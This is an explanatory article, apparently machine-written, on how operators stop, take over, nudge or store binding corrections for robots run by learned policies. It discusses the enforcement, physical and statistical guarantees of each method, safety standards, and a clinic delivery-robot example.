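# Operator overrides of learned robot behaviour: guarantees, escalation and logging of corrections

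## What an operator override is and what it can promise

An operator override is any input by which a person with authority over a robot replaces, changes or blocks what its control software would have done. That person, the *operator*, may stand next to the robot or watch it through a camera from another building. Overrides matter more now because many newer robots run a *learned policy*, a trained model that turns what the robot senses into its next movements, instead of following steps an engineer wrote in advance, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a model what it will do in an unfamiliar room.

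These policies still fail often. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark records in which π0.5, a well-known policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input, succeeded in just under 47% of 667 runs. Even much better policies would still need people nearby. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

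A clinic might use a one-armed wheeled robot to restock shelves, carrying gloves, trays of vials and bottles of saline from a store room to the wards. The staff might tell it never to carry liquids past the staircase. That would be a sensible rule. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* warns that the company's own one-armed wheeled robot may drive off stairs and topple onto someone, and tells users to keep the robot at least 3 metres from stairs.

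### From camera to motor

Cameras and joint sensors measure the scene and the robot's posture. The policy takes in those readings, usually together with an instruction in words, and computes an *action chunk*: a short run of future movements, which the robot then executes one after another. A low-level controller converts each movement into torques, and the motors apply them. A common form of controller, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, set out in their survey of the field, is

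u = K(a − q) + B(ȧ − q̇) + f

Here a is the target joint angle set by the policy, q is the measured angle, and the dotted terms are the corresponding speeds. K sets how stiffly the joint pulls toward its target, B damps the motion, and f compensates for gravity and other loads. This kind of controller corrects small tracking errors many times a second, but it tracks a bad target as closely as a good one.

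Executing movements in chunks can delay an operator's intervention. Gao and colleagues give the example of π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, which predicts 50 movements and executes 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot's control rate, before it computes new ones. Those movements take 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively, during which new camera images do not alter the sequence unless something interrupts it. If computing a chunk takes 100 milliseconds and each movement lasts 20, the 25th movement is based on an image 580 milliseconds old. A clinic robot moving at one metre per second would travel half a metre or more during a single chunk. An override that changes the policy's input therefore has no effect until the queued movements finish, unless it also cancels them.

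Operators can intervene at every stage. At the highest level, they can change the instruction. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) applies short spoken-style corrections to a policy that has finished training, and finds that the failures people can fix this way are errors of magnitude and timing, such as a clinic robot's arm stopping short of the shelf. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes systems in which a verbal correction changes the motion under way or updates the controller's safety constraints.

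One stage further down, the operator can influence the policy while it is generating a chunk. π0.5 starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a motion, and Song and colleagues pull each refinement toward the operator's joystick command. Other systems wait until the policy has finished and alter its output. A *safety filter* also acts at this stage, between the policy and the motors. It is a separate component that checks each command and changes or blocks any that would lead to a forbidden state. Buttons act at the lowest stage. The "runstop" on Hello Robot's machine, for instance, disables motion control in the firmware, underneath any running policy.

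An override near the motors depends on fewer components working properly, but it can convey very little. An operator can redirect the robot to another shelf with a sentence, but can only halt it with a power switch.

### The kinds of override

A *stop* only ends motion, and the robot may still have its destination in memory. *Releasing the emergency stop*, from the University of Hertfordshire, cautions users of one of its robots that the old navigation goal may still be set after release, in which case the robot immediately tries to reach it. If a nurse stops a robot that is heading for the staircase with a bottle of saline, then releases the button without cancelling the delivery, the robot could set off for the stairs again.

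In a *takeover*, the operator's actions fully replace the policy's for a while. The nurse picks up a joystick and drives the robot to the lift. A *nudge* is a partial override, in which the robot executes a mixture:

a = (1 − α)·a_robot + α·a_operator

Here a_robot is the policy's action, a_operator is the person's, and α, between 0 and 1, is the operator's share of the combined action. At α = 0 the policy alone controls the robot, and α = 1 is a takeover. If the clinic robot reaches slightly too far left for a shelf, a light nudge corrects it. But if the policy steers 10 centimetres left, toward the stairs, and the nurse pushes 10 centimetres right, the two cancel at α = 0.5 and the robot goes straight ahead, which neither commanded. At α = 0.8 it moves 6 centimetres right.

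Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw this problem in practice when they tested such mixtures on π0.5 in *SAPS*. (They define α as the robot's share, so their values run the other way.) Fourteen people used a gamepad to help a simulated arm. An even blend succeeded in 44.0% of attempts, the same as steering by hand with no policy, while full takeover reached 65.5%. A third rule, which raises the operator's share as the two commands diverge in direction, reached 75.0%. Zhou, Yang and colleagues think the even blend probably did poorly because one task needed sustained motion directly against the policy. On a real arm, with 13 people and different tasks, the even blend reached 64.3%, full takeover 77.4% and the policy alone 8.3%. Fixed mixtures seem to work tolerably when the person and the policy roughly agree about where to go. They are poorly suited to prohibitions, such as keeping a robot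 off a staircase, because the operator then opposes the policy's motion.

In the same system, the policy regains full control when the operator's command falls below a tiny threshold. The robot therefore carries on when the operator lets go of the stick, and a nurse who wants it to wait has to use a stop. Not every action can be averaged. A gripper is either open or closed, so Zhou and colleagues treat it separately and, on the real arm, lock in the operator's choice for up to five seconds.

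A *pinned correction*, unlike a stop, takeover or nudge, does not require someone to be watching. It is a stored correction, such as "Never carry liquids past the staircase", that the robot applies ahead of the policy whenever a condition is met, until an authorised person removes it. "Pinned correction" is a working term, since the literature has no settled name. The closest existing idea is probably the rule layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which sits between a robot's planning software and its body. The layer checks each request to use a skill against written rules and returns one of four results: allow, modify, deny or escalate to a person. For the saline delivery, it might deny the route or modify it to use the lift, but something must first establish that the bottle contains liquid. Gao and colleagues make the general point that checking a formal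 rule exactly does not guarantee a correct judgement about whether its condition holds.

With *approval before acting*, the robot proposes a movement and waits for a person to agree. The clinic robot might display its planned route on a tablet and wait until a pharmacist confirms. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the operator sees a preview of the proposed motion overlaid on the real workspace and can take over before the error happens. But this is closer to a veto than an approval, because the robot still moves if the operator isn't paying attention.

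In the last kind, *forced escalation*, a rule or monitor makes the robot halt or wait and hands the decision to a person, whatever the policy would have done next. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), the robot holds its position once the monitor fires, and a person supplies the correction. *AutoIntervene* (2026) also returns control automatically when the policy's proposals score well enough again. Song and colleagues tie the handover to a phase of the task, with the person taking over just before the robot grasps or releases something, when they find that policies most often fail. The clinic robot might halt before the landing because it cannot classify an unlabelled carton. Waiting helps only if the robot can wait in a *safe state*, a physical condition in which it can remain without causing harm. Standing still usually qualifies for a wheeled base on a flat floor, but a legged robot frozen in mid-stride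 may fall over.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Claims that an operator "can always override" a robot tend to run together three different promises.

An *enforcement guarantee* is an assurance that the override reaches the motors and that nothing else can command them. Qin and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their rule layer. The robot's execution side accepts requests through only one channel, and every request in that channel must pass the rules, so no denied request can get through. Their logs from simulated trials contain no exceptions. The proof assumes that there is no other channel, so a forgotten maintenance port would break it. It also covers only requests to *start* a skill. Once a skill is running, a separate monitor has to detect violations, and in the simulation it caught 61.3% of them. That figure mostly reflects the detector sensitivities the researchers chose,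 which averaged 60%, so it does not measure the performance of any real monitor. Some manufacturers promise less. Hello Robot states that its runstop is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and that "no safety guarantees are made by its function."

A *physical safety guarantee* is an assurance, under a stated model of the robot and its surroundings, that the robot never enters a forbidden state. A stop can violate this guarantee even when it is perfectly enforced. PAL Robotics warns in *TIAGo power management and docking* that the emergency stop on one wheeled robot with arms switches the motors off and "the arms will fall down", and recommends having two people present. In the controller equation above, f is the term that holds the arm up, and it disappears when the power is cut. On a newer model, the emergency stop engages brakes instead, according to PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Pro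 power management and docking*. In *Potential Risks*, Doosan Robotics lists an object falling from the tool during a sudden power shortage among the hazards of its arms. So the nurse's stop may reach the motors at once and halt the wheels well short of the stairs, but still make the robot drop a tray of vials. Risks like these are why machinery standards grade stops partly by whether power stays on.

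Takeovers can go wrong in the same way. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robot hands with 21 movable joints, which an operator controls with a sensor glove. When control switched straight to the glove, the robot's fingers jumped to match the operator's hand pose, as designed, and the robot often dropped its tool or let go of a drill's trigger. Their remedy makes the robot follow only the changes in the operator's finger positions after takeover, which cut the jump by 99.8% on one task.

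Physical safety can also hold when enforcement fails. Suppose the nurse's wireless joystick loses its connection and the takeover never arrives, but an onboard safety filter still keeps the wheels 3 metres from the stairs. This protection depends, among other things, on an up-to-date position estimate, an accurate model of how the robot moves, and a safe command still being available. There may be no safe command if the robot is still outside the 3-metre limit but already moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

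A *statistical guarantee* is an assurance about average behaviour or error rates that holds while conditions resemble the data behind it. Gao and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. It uses past examples to calibrate a shortlist of possible actions that includes a correct one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the shortlist contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. The guarantee holds on average across new tasks of the same sort, not for any single instruction. It must be rechecked when conditions change, such as when bottles come from a new supplier, and it does not certify physical safety.

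Testing also yields promises of this kind, but they are weaker than they sound. If the clinic robot makes 50 independent deliveries without carrying liquid past the staircase, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. By the usual approximation of 3/n, showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs. Even then, the guarantee would be statistical, with no mechanism to prevent the policy from taking the saline past the stairs tomorrow.

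### Who should have the last word

There are five competing views on how these overrides should work. The simplest is that the operator's stop or takeover always wins, because someone must be able to end whatever is happening. The second is to store corrections as binding rules, so that nobody has to catch the same mistake twice. The third is to train corrections into the policy, in the hope that it will also behave better in situations that no rule anticipated. The fourth is to set a fixed safety limit that overrules both robot and operator, since operators make mistakes too. The fifth is to let the robot judge whether to obey an instruction. These views differ in which guarantee they give up and how far they trust the operator. The evidence for trusting operators is weaker than one might expect. When eight people supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL* (2026), the human's action was better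 than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections.

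## The view that the operator's stop or takeover always wins

On this view, an operator's command to stop or take over a robot always overrides the learned policy, whatever the policy would have done next. The idea comes from factory machinery. Engineers who design presses, saws and welding robots assume that the control software will sometimes be wrong, so they give people a way to stop dangerous movements without relying on the software.

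### Why the stop has its own circuit

The best argument for this arrangement is that a policy can be wrong without any outward sign. Barak Or (2026) warns in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* that a black-box model can issue a harmful action while appearing confident. If the clinic robot's policy mistakes the top of the staircase for a level corridor, its output will look much the same as in a real corridor. A stop that worked only when the policy detected a problem would fail in cases like this, when the nurse needs it.

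Machine designers run the stop on separate hardware. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company's robot arms have two independent safety channels that monitor each other so that no single fault can disable the stop. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have an emergency stop that is independent of its other stop functions.

Engineers can also estimate how often such a circuit will fail dangerously, leaving the stop unable to work when someone needs it. The ISO 13849-1 standard grades circuits by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, using *performance levels* (PL) from a to e. PL c requires fewer than 3 such failures per million hours, and PL d fewer than 1. A robot that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, so at PL d the chance that its stop fails dangerously in a given year is below 0.9%.

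DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to that standard from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that designers calculate the figure from the expected lifetime of the components, the effectiveness of automatic self-tests, and the circuit's ability to keep working after a fault. The calculation doesn't involve the policy, so the figure still holds when a developer installs a new one. By contrast, 3,000 clean test runs of the old policy are weak evidence about the new one.

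But the figure does not account for every risk. Dirt, overheating or a short circuit can disable both channels at once. Designers guard against this with a checklist of counter-measures, on which they must score at least 65 points out of 100. Design errors, including software errors, need separate precautions. DGUV also cautions that a safety circuit reduces risk only if someone defined its function correctly at the start. A clinic can learn from the rating how reliably the motors will lose power, but not whether they should lose power while the arm is holding glass vials above a patient.

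An annex to ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, gives the emergency stop a lower default performance level (PL c) than the protective stop that sensors trigger automatically (PL d), according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The default therefore allows up to three times as many failures in the emergency stop. This is probably because designers treat the button as a last resort if fences, scanners and speed limits fail. Universal Robots certifies both stops at PL d. Still, anyone who makes the operator's button a robot's main defence needs it to be more reliable than the standard requires by default.

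### How motion ends

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to motor power. In a *category 0* stop, the robot loses power at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes this as uncontrolled, because each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its planned path. In a *category 1* stop, the motors bring the robot to rest along its path and lose power only once it is still. In a *category 2* stop, the motors bring the robot to rest and keep their power, so the controller keeps holding the arm up. This is the gentlest stop for a load such as a tray of vials, but it depends on the controller and power supply continuing to work, so something has to monitor the robot for movement.

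Controlled stops have an odd consequence for learned policies. If the controller treats the current action chunk as the planned path, the robot covers its last stretch along the very route to which the nurse objected. The length of that stretch is

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking begins and b is the deceleration. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the clinic robot travels another 0.6 metres. If its maker halves the deceleration to keep bottles from sliding off, it travels 1.1 metres. Universal Robots includes limits on stopping time and stopping distance among the safety functions that installers can set.

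These categories describe how motion ends. ISO 10218-1:2025, the standard for industrial robots themselves, also has separate clauses for stops with different purposes. A person presses an *emergency stop* when there is danger. A safety device, such as a scanner that detects someone approaching, triggers a *protective stop*. A *normal stop* is for routine occasions, such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that a normal stop should not make the robot release its load, and that it is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop routinely. This could matter a good deal for learned policies, since anyone supervising a policy that fails often will want to halt it many times a day for non-emergency reasons.

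Stops with the same purpose can belong to different categories. On Universal Robots' arms, the emergency stop is category 1 and the sensor-triggered stop is category 2. ABB's manual for one of its industrial arms lists category 0 as the default for the emergency stop, although it describes category 1 stops as preferable. An emergency stop could therefore slow one arm down along its path, while another arm may swing off its path.

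### Why releasing the button must not restart the robot

Even after a successful emergency stop, the University of Hertfordshire's robot may set off for its old destination as soon as someone releases the stop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, forbids this in the machinery it covers. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one, and as a rule a person then has to start the machine deliberately.

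After an emergency stop on ABB's arm, the operator resets the stop by hand and then presses a separate "Motors On" button. The two steps protect people who cannot see each other. A nurse may have pressed the stop because a colleague's sleeve was caught in the gripper, and someone who later releases it may not know that.

Protective stops, by contrast, can end without human action. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a *monitored standstill*, a category 2 stop that begins when sensors detect a person. The robot may resume by itself once the sensors confirm that nobody is in the area. The EU Regulation likewise lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human action if this creates no hazard. An operator who stops a robot by entering its area therefore can't rely on it to stay stopped after they leave.

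The Regulation's clauses on starting and stopping do not require the robot to erase anything from its memory, so it may resume the old delivery even after a deliberate restart. A careful designer would clear both the destination and the unfinished action chunk at every stop.

### Who outranks whom

Annex III of the European Union's Regulation sets an order of precedence for commands. If a pharmacist with a tablet presses start while a nurse beside the clinic robot presses stop, the robot must stop, because stop controls have priority over start controls. If a technician at a control desk selects manual mode, that mode overrides everything except the emergency stop, which must work in all modes. A takeover therefore legally overrides the policy. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stops.

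ISO 10218-1:2025 includes a safety function called *single point of control*. As Universal Robots describes it, only one source can command the arm at a time. While someone is using the handheld control unit, or *teach pendant*, programs on outside computers cannot start any motion, and the pendant can always take back control. A learned policy will often run on such a computer, so this amounts to an enforcement guarantee for takeovers. Universal Robots plans to have its arms certified to the new standard by January 2027. Some industrial network links will stay open for exchanging data and signals with other equipment, so an installer may want to check whether a gripper connected that way still responds to the policy's computer.

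The new standard also requires the pendant to have a three-position switch. In manual mode, the robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the operator lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. In the gamepad system that Zhou and colleagues tested, letting go of the stick returned control to the policy. The three-position switch seems a much better default when the robot is near people.

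The Regulation restricts takeovers more when the operator is far away. The remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its working area, directly or through a camera. Steering the clinic robot from another building to a different shelf is instead a job for a *driver*, a separate role under the Regulation that includes guiding a machine by remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control or if an expected confirmation signal does not arrive in time, so a remote takeover lasts only as long as the connection. Operators also may not change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, which supports the case for fixed safety limits.

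The Regulation's general section on stopping does not apply to the travel of wheeled robots. Instead, the driver must be able to slow and stop the machine with a main control, backed by an independent emergency device where safety requires one. The general rules on stops therefore apply to the clinic robot's arm but not to its wheels, which have separate braking rules.

The Regulation also describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A maker cannot leave out a scanner or a speed limit just because a nurse can press the button. In this respect, the law differs from the view that the operator always wins. It gives the operator's stop priority over the machine's other commands, but it does not let the machine's safety depend on the operator using that stop.

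The clause most relevant to learned behaviour is also the vaguest. It must be possible at all times to correct a machine that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, in order to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation's list of definitions includes neither "self-evolving" nor "correct". A robot that updates its policy from each day's corrections is surely self-evolving, but a policy that its maker trained once and froze before sale may not be. It is also unclear whether a stop button counts as a means of correction. A stop ends a wrong movement but doesn't correct the behaviour that caused it, so the more natural reading is probably that someone must be able to change the behaviour.

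### When stopping is the dangerous act

Most of these rules suit a machine that is harmless once it is still and unpowered, but a humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its lean. A rough model treats it as a stiff pole with its mass at a height h of 0.9 metres. Without correction, a lean soon grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, or about every 0.3 seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 2 degrees therefore reaches 30 degrees in roughly one second. A real robot whose knees fold when the power goes would probably fall sooner. A category 0 stop can therefore end a wrong movement but make the robot fall.

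ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not suffice because the one for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 does not deal with industrial settings. The new standard was still a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that committee members were reviewing it, and several stages remain before publication. A parallel project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

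The draft would not help the clinic much, because it excludes workplaces open to the public and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. The introduction to ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) also restricts that standard to workplaces where the public is excluded. A robot that restocks shelves near patients probably fits best under the service-robot standard. CEN's *Robotics* (2024) is a draft revision of that standard for non-industrial and non-medical uses.

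Makers can bring a balancing robot down gently instead. Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, can kneel, and once on its knees it no longer has to balance. The Regulation leaves room for this by requiring an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and to trigger protective movements where necessary. A robot that kneels before its power is cut is in effect making a category 1 stop that includes a change of posture.

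But kneeling weakens the best argument for the view, which is that a separate stop circuit does not depend on the software. A robot can kneel only if its motors, joint sensors and balance software keep working for another second or two, so a fault in the balance software may leave it unable to kneel. A designer could have the robot try to kneel and cut the power after a fixed time regardless. That limits how long a faulty robot can keep moving, but the robot may still fall, so people have to stay out of range.

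The Regulation also allows an *operational stop*, in which the motors keep their power and the machine monitors that it remains stopped. A humanoid in an operational stop stays standing and keeps balancing, but a hard push or an empty battery could make it fall. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the industrial robot standard, matches the protective stop to the corresponding clause of the older law. The Regulation lets the maker omit an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

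Loads pose a similar problem even for robots that can stand without power. Under the Regulation, nothing that a machine is holding may fall, even if the power fails. The rule is meant to prevent what happens with the older PAL Robotics machine, whose arms drop when someone presses its emergency stop. Brakes in the joints can hold up an arm, and a spring can keep a gripper closed on a tray of vials. But if a person's finger is caught in the gripper when the power fails, the spring will keep it trapped.

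### Withdrawing permission in mid-action

Operators also stop robots when nothing dangerous is happening. A pharmacist may cancel a delivery over a wrong order while the clinic robot has a vial halfway onto a shelf. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams should decide in advance how a robot exits each action when someone withdraws its authorisation. For the vial, the approved exit might be to finish placing it, retract the arm and wait.

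Gill-Lakhowal starts from the fact that a physical action, unlike many database transactions, cannot simply be undone halfway through. Gill-Lakhowal also separates withdrawn authority from faults and hazards, since a safe action can still be unauthorised. Some plants may already have suitable exits defined through PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, or ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes, but engineers should check that these exits cover every action. The proposed test withdraws authorisation at random points and compares what the robot does with the approved plan. If 300 such withdrawals produced no bad exit, that would suggest, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% go wrong, using the 3/n approximation. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends that teams document how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

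This is a sensible improvement on freezing in place, but it gives the final decision to whoever approved the exit plan. If the robot finishes placing the vial after the pharmacist has cancelled the order, it is following a plan that someone approved, perhaps months earlier, without being able to know that the shelf would be loose today. An approved exit is suitable for a cancelled order, but the emergency stop has to remain available during the exit in case of an emergency such as a trapped hand.

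### Pausing the learning does not stop the robot

Some robots go on learning while they work, and an operator who sees one misbehave may be tempted to pause the learning. This has no immediate effect on its movements. A policy can be written as

a = π_θ(o)

where o is what the robot senses, a is the action and θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Learning changes θ, but acting only requires θ to have some value. With learning paused, the policy goes on turning each new camera image into movements, using the parameters it already has. If it was about to carry saline past the staircase, it will still do so.

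Stopping the robot does not necessarily pause its training. Training can continue on another computer, using recordings the robot has already made, so the robot may restart with different parameters. The Regulation requires makers to prevent potentially hazardous changes during a learning phase. Even so, an operator who suspects that a recent update caused the trouble needs separate controls for stopping the robot and pausing its training, and probably a way to restore the previous version.

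### Where the guarantee ends

The case for letting the operator's stop always win is very strong, while the case for takeovers is more conditional. A rated stop provides an enforcement guarantee with a known failure rate, whichever policy is running. It does not guarantee that the robot will still be standing or holding its load afterwards. That is a matter of physical safety, which has to be worked out for each body and task. A stop also has no effect until somebody presses the button, and whether people do so in time is an empirical question. Because a stop leaves the policy unchanged, the nurse who halts the saline delivery at the staircase may have to do so again the next day.

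## The view that corrections should be stored as binding rules

On this view, an operator should have to correct a robot only once, by leaving it a pinned correction, which is stored as a binding rule. For example, if a nurse halts the same saline delivery every morning, a stored rule could halt it instead.

### The parts of a pinned correction

A pinned correction, or *pin*, has to contain more than the sentence the operator spoke. The working format below splits "Never carry liquids past the staircase" into seven parts.

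| Part | Purpose | The staircase pin |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Defines when the pin applies | The load contains liquid and the route comes within 3 metres of the stairs |
| Matcher | Detects whether the condition holds | Checks the order record for the load and the map for the stairs |
| Effect | Changes what the robot does | Blocks the route |
| Scope | Limits the pin to certain robots, tasks or places | All delivery robots on the ground floor |
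| Expiry | Sets when the pin lapses or needs review | Review after 90 days |
| Author | Identifies who is responsible for it | The charge nurse |
| Rank | Settles conflicts with other pins | Above delivery preferences, below the emergency stop |

Whenever the robot's planning software or policy proposes something, a separate program gathers the current pins that cover this robot and task. It runs their matchers, sorts the matching pins by rank, applies the winning effect and passes the result toward the motors, all without changing the policy.

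A pin can have four effects. A *block* rejects the proposed action, and the pin's author must also decide what the robot does instead, since standing still is an action too. *Asking* makes the robot wait while a person decides. A *shift* adds a fixed amount to the policy's movement, such as two centimetres further down. A *replacement* swaps one action for another. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot taught to pass a knife by moving it forward, wherever the other person's hand is. One spoken sentence, beginning "When you pass me the knife", replaces that step in the stored script with a movement toward the person, written as a single line that anyone can check.

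### When two pins conflict

Suppose the pharmacist adds a second pin that sends urgent saline to the ward by the shortest route. That route passes the stairs, so both pins match the same delivery. A reasonable procedure compares their ranks first. If the ranks are equal, the pin with the more restrictive effect wins, so a block beats a replacement. If that doesn't settle it, the more specific pin wins, then the newer one. If the two are still tied, the robot asks.

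The order of these tests matters. If the clinic tested for specificity before restrictiveness, the pharmacist's pin about urgent saline would take precedence over the nurse's general pin about liquids, and the robot would go past the stairs. It seems safer to let only a higher-ranked pin lift a block.

Pins can also block a delivery together without contradicting each other. If the cleaning staff add a pin that keeps robots out of the lift until noon, the saline has no permitted route all morning. A robot that stands still obeys both pins, so a search for contradictory pairs would not find the problem. Someone has to test the pins together against real deliveries.

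### A pin that arrives in the middle of a movement

Suppose a robot executes 25 movements of 20 milliseconds each before its policy produces a new action chunk, and the nurse sets the pin after the tenth. If the software checks pins only when the policy produces a new chunk, the robot still makes the other 15 movements. They take 0.3 seconds, so at one metre per second the robot travels another 30 centimetres.

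Checking every movement just before it reaches the motors cuts the delay to 20 milliseconds. But the policy planned those movements as a sequence, and dropping two from the middle could make the next one a sudden jump. It is probably better to cancel the rest of the chunk, bring the robot to a controlled stop and compute a new chunk with the pin in force. The matchers also have to keep running during a chunk, because the camera may not get a clear view of the bottle until then.

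A correction can also arrive partway through a task. Thierauf and colleagues built a system that determines whether the robot can drop its current action and start the corrected one at once, or must first undo what it has done. The system requires a robot that can halt safely and promptly. In a user study, people's interpretations of such corrections matched the system's at least 90% of the time.

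The staircase pin creates a case of this kind if it arrives when the robot is already on the landing with the saline. Every way out takes a liquid past the stairs, so strict enforcement strands the robot on the landing, the worst place for it to stop. The pin therefore needs to provide for this case, for example by letting the robot go back the way it came or wait for someone to take the bottle.

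### A rule layer between the planner and the body

Qin and colleagues offer the fullest design for enforcing such rules. For each skill that the planning software can request, such as grasping or navigating, their framework lists the preconditions, the risk level, the permissions needed and whether the robot can undo it. A request must first pass an admission check on whether the robot may use that skill in its current setting. The framework then applies the rules, each of the form "if this condition holds, return this outcome".

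A request can be allowed, denied, escalated or modified. Modifying a request makes it fit the rules, so the planner doesn't have to start again. For instance, a grasp near people might go ahead with less force and at lower speed. These four outcomes cover the effects of a pin fairly well, since a replacement or a shift is a kind of modification.

The framework also has five modes of human authority, which a site can set by policy:

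- *Approval-required*: a person confirms each action before it starts.
- *Approval-on-escalation*: a person confirms only high-risk actions.
- *Interrupt-enabled*: a person can pause or stop the robot at any time.
- *Takeover-enabled*: a person can assume direct control.
- *Review-only*: a person inspects the record afterwards.

The clinic might require approval for controlled drugs but only review glove deliveries. Review-only is an odd option on the list because it lets nobody prevent anything.

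The proof that no request bypasses the layer is by contradiction. A request that reached the motors without passing both checks would have had to go through the layer. The layer stops any request that fails the admission check, and if the rules deny or escalate a request, the layer sends it to a log or a person instead of to the motors.

That holds only while every command to the motors passes through the layer. On a real robot, a joystick, a technician's laptop and the maker's remote-support link might each bypass it, and an installer would have to close these channels or route them through the layer. The framework also assumes that the rules don't contradict each other and that they cover every skill and setting. A clinic therefore has to settle conflicts between pins before it can rely on the result.

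Qin and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated arm with a mobile base. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for simple fixed rules. Two filters modelled on earlier systems also scored 96.2%, so the improvement over fixed rules comes from checking requests against context before the action starts, which all three do. In one breakdown, 17 of 507 unauthorised requests got through. The layer checked all 17, but its rules did not classify them as violations, for example when the robot used a permitted skill in the wrong setting.

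For violations that began after a skill had started, the framework cut the rate at which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Four of the five comparison systems had a rate of 100% because they had no monitor to stop the robot. The fifth, in which each skill ran its own safety checks, had a rate of 64.9%. Detection does not account for all of the improvement, since the rate was 79.6% even with the detectors' sensitivity set to zero. The monitor caught 75.8% of skills that failed to achieve their intended result, 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The staircase pin would depend on detecting entry into a forbidden zone.

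A simulation of this kind can show that the layer's logic works, but not that a real robot would supply it with accurate information. The simulated rules never rejected a legitimate request, largely because they used declared facts about each skill and setting, with no camera images to interpret. Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in practice. The layer blocked every unapproved high-risk request, but the human approvals were random draws, so the simulation did not test whether people would approve the right requests.

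The design would still have two limitations on real hardware. If the layer crashes, everything halts by default, which is a poor choice for a robot that needs power to stay upright. The layer also needs requests for named skills. A policy such as π0.5 produces a stream of unnamed movements, so the layer could limit the robot's speed or position but could not recognise "delivering saline" in a list of joint angles.

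### A rule layer that stopped everything

A rule layer can fail badly while appearing to succeed. In a companion paper, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a rule layer checked individual movements against limits on speed, workspace and forbidden zones. On five simulated single-arm tasks, it cut violations by 98 to 100%, mostly by replacing the robot's whole command, including the gripper command, with zeros.

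There were two mistakes. Someone had placed a forbidden zone 10 centimetres wide in the middle of the arm's workspace, and the software widened it by 8 centimetres on every side. The program also gave the rules a default position inside that zone instead of the arm's real position. Supplying the real position didn't fix this, because the badly placed zone still blocked 75 to 100% of steps. No task succeeded with the layer on. This is weak evidence against the layer, because only one task had a policy that ever succeeded without it, and that policy succeeded in just 2% of attempts. But the original test didn't measure success at all, so the layer got a nearly perfect score even though it paralysed the robot.

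Qin and colleagues draw two checks from this, both easy to run. The rules should permit a path known to be good, and the position they use should match the one the robot reports. Before activating the staircase pin, the clinic could replay last week's successful glove deliveries and confirm that the pin blocks none of them.

The same paper weakens the claim that stored rules are easy to audit because people can read them. One of its rules was labelled as a force limit but was a second speed limit and did not measure force. An auditor needs to check what a rule does in a test case as well as read its label.

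### Recognising the condition

The main weakness of a pin is its matcher. Suppose the matcher recognises liquids 95% of the time and the robot enforces every matched pin. If the errors are independent, the chance of no miss in 20 liquid deliveries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the clinic would need a matcher that recognises liquids about 99.7% of the time. If the robot must also recognise the stairs by camera, and each recognition is 95% reliable, it gets both right about 90% of the time, and the chance of no miss in 20 deliveries falls to about 13%.

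So a pin can guarantee enforcement in the cases it matches but offer only a statistical guarantee overall. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A matcher that cannot recognise one supplier's frosted bottles may miss all of them, so the clinic might see no failures for months and then one on every delivery.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 20 of 400 deliveries contain liquid, and the matcher mistakes 5% of dry loads for liquids. It then correctly blocks 19 of the 20 liquid deliveries and wrongly blocks 19 of the 380 dry ones. Staff who find that half of all blocks are mistaken may well start deleting pins.

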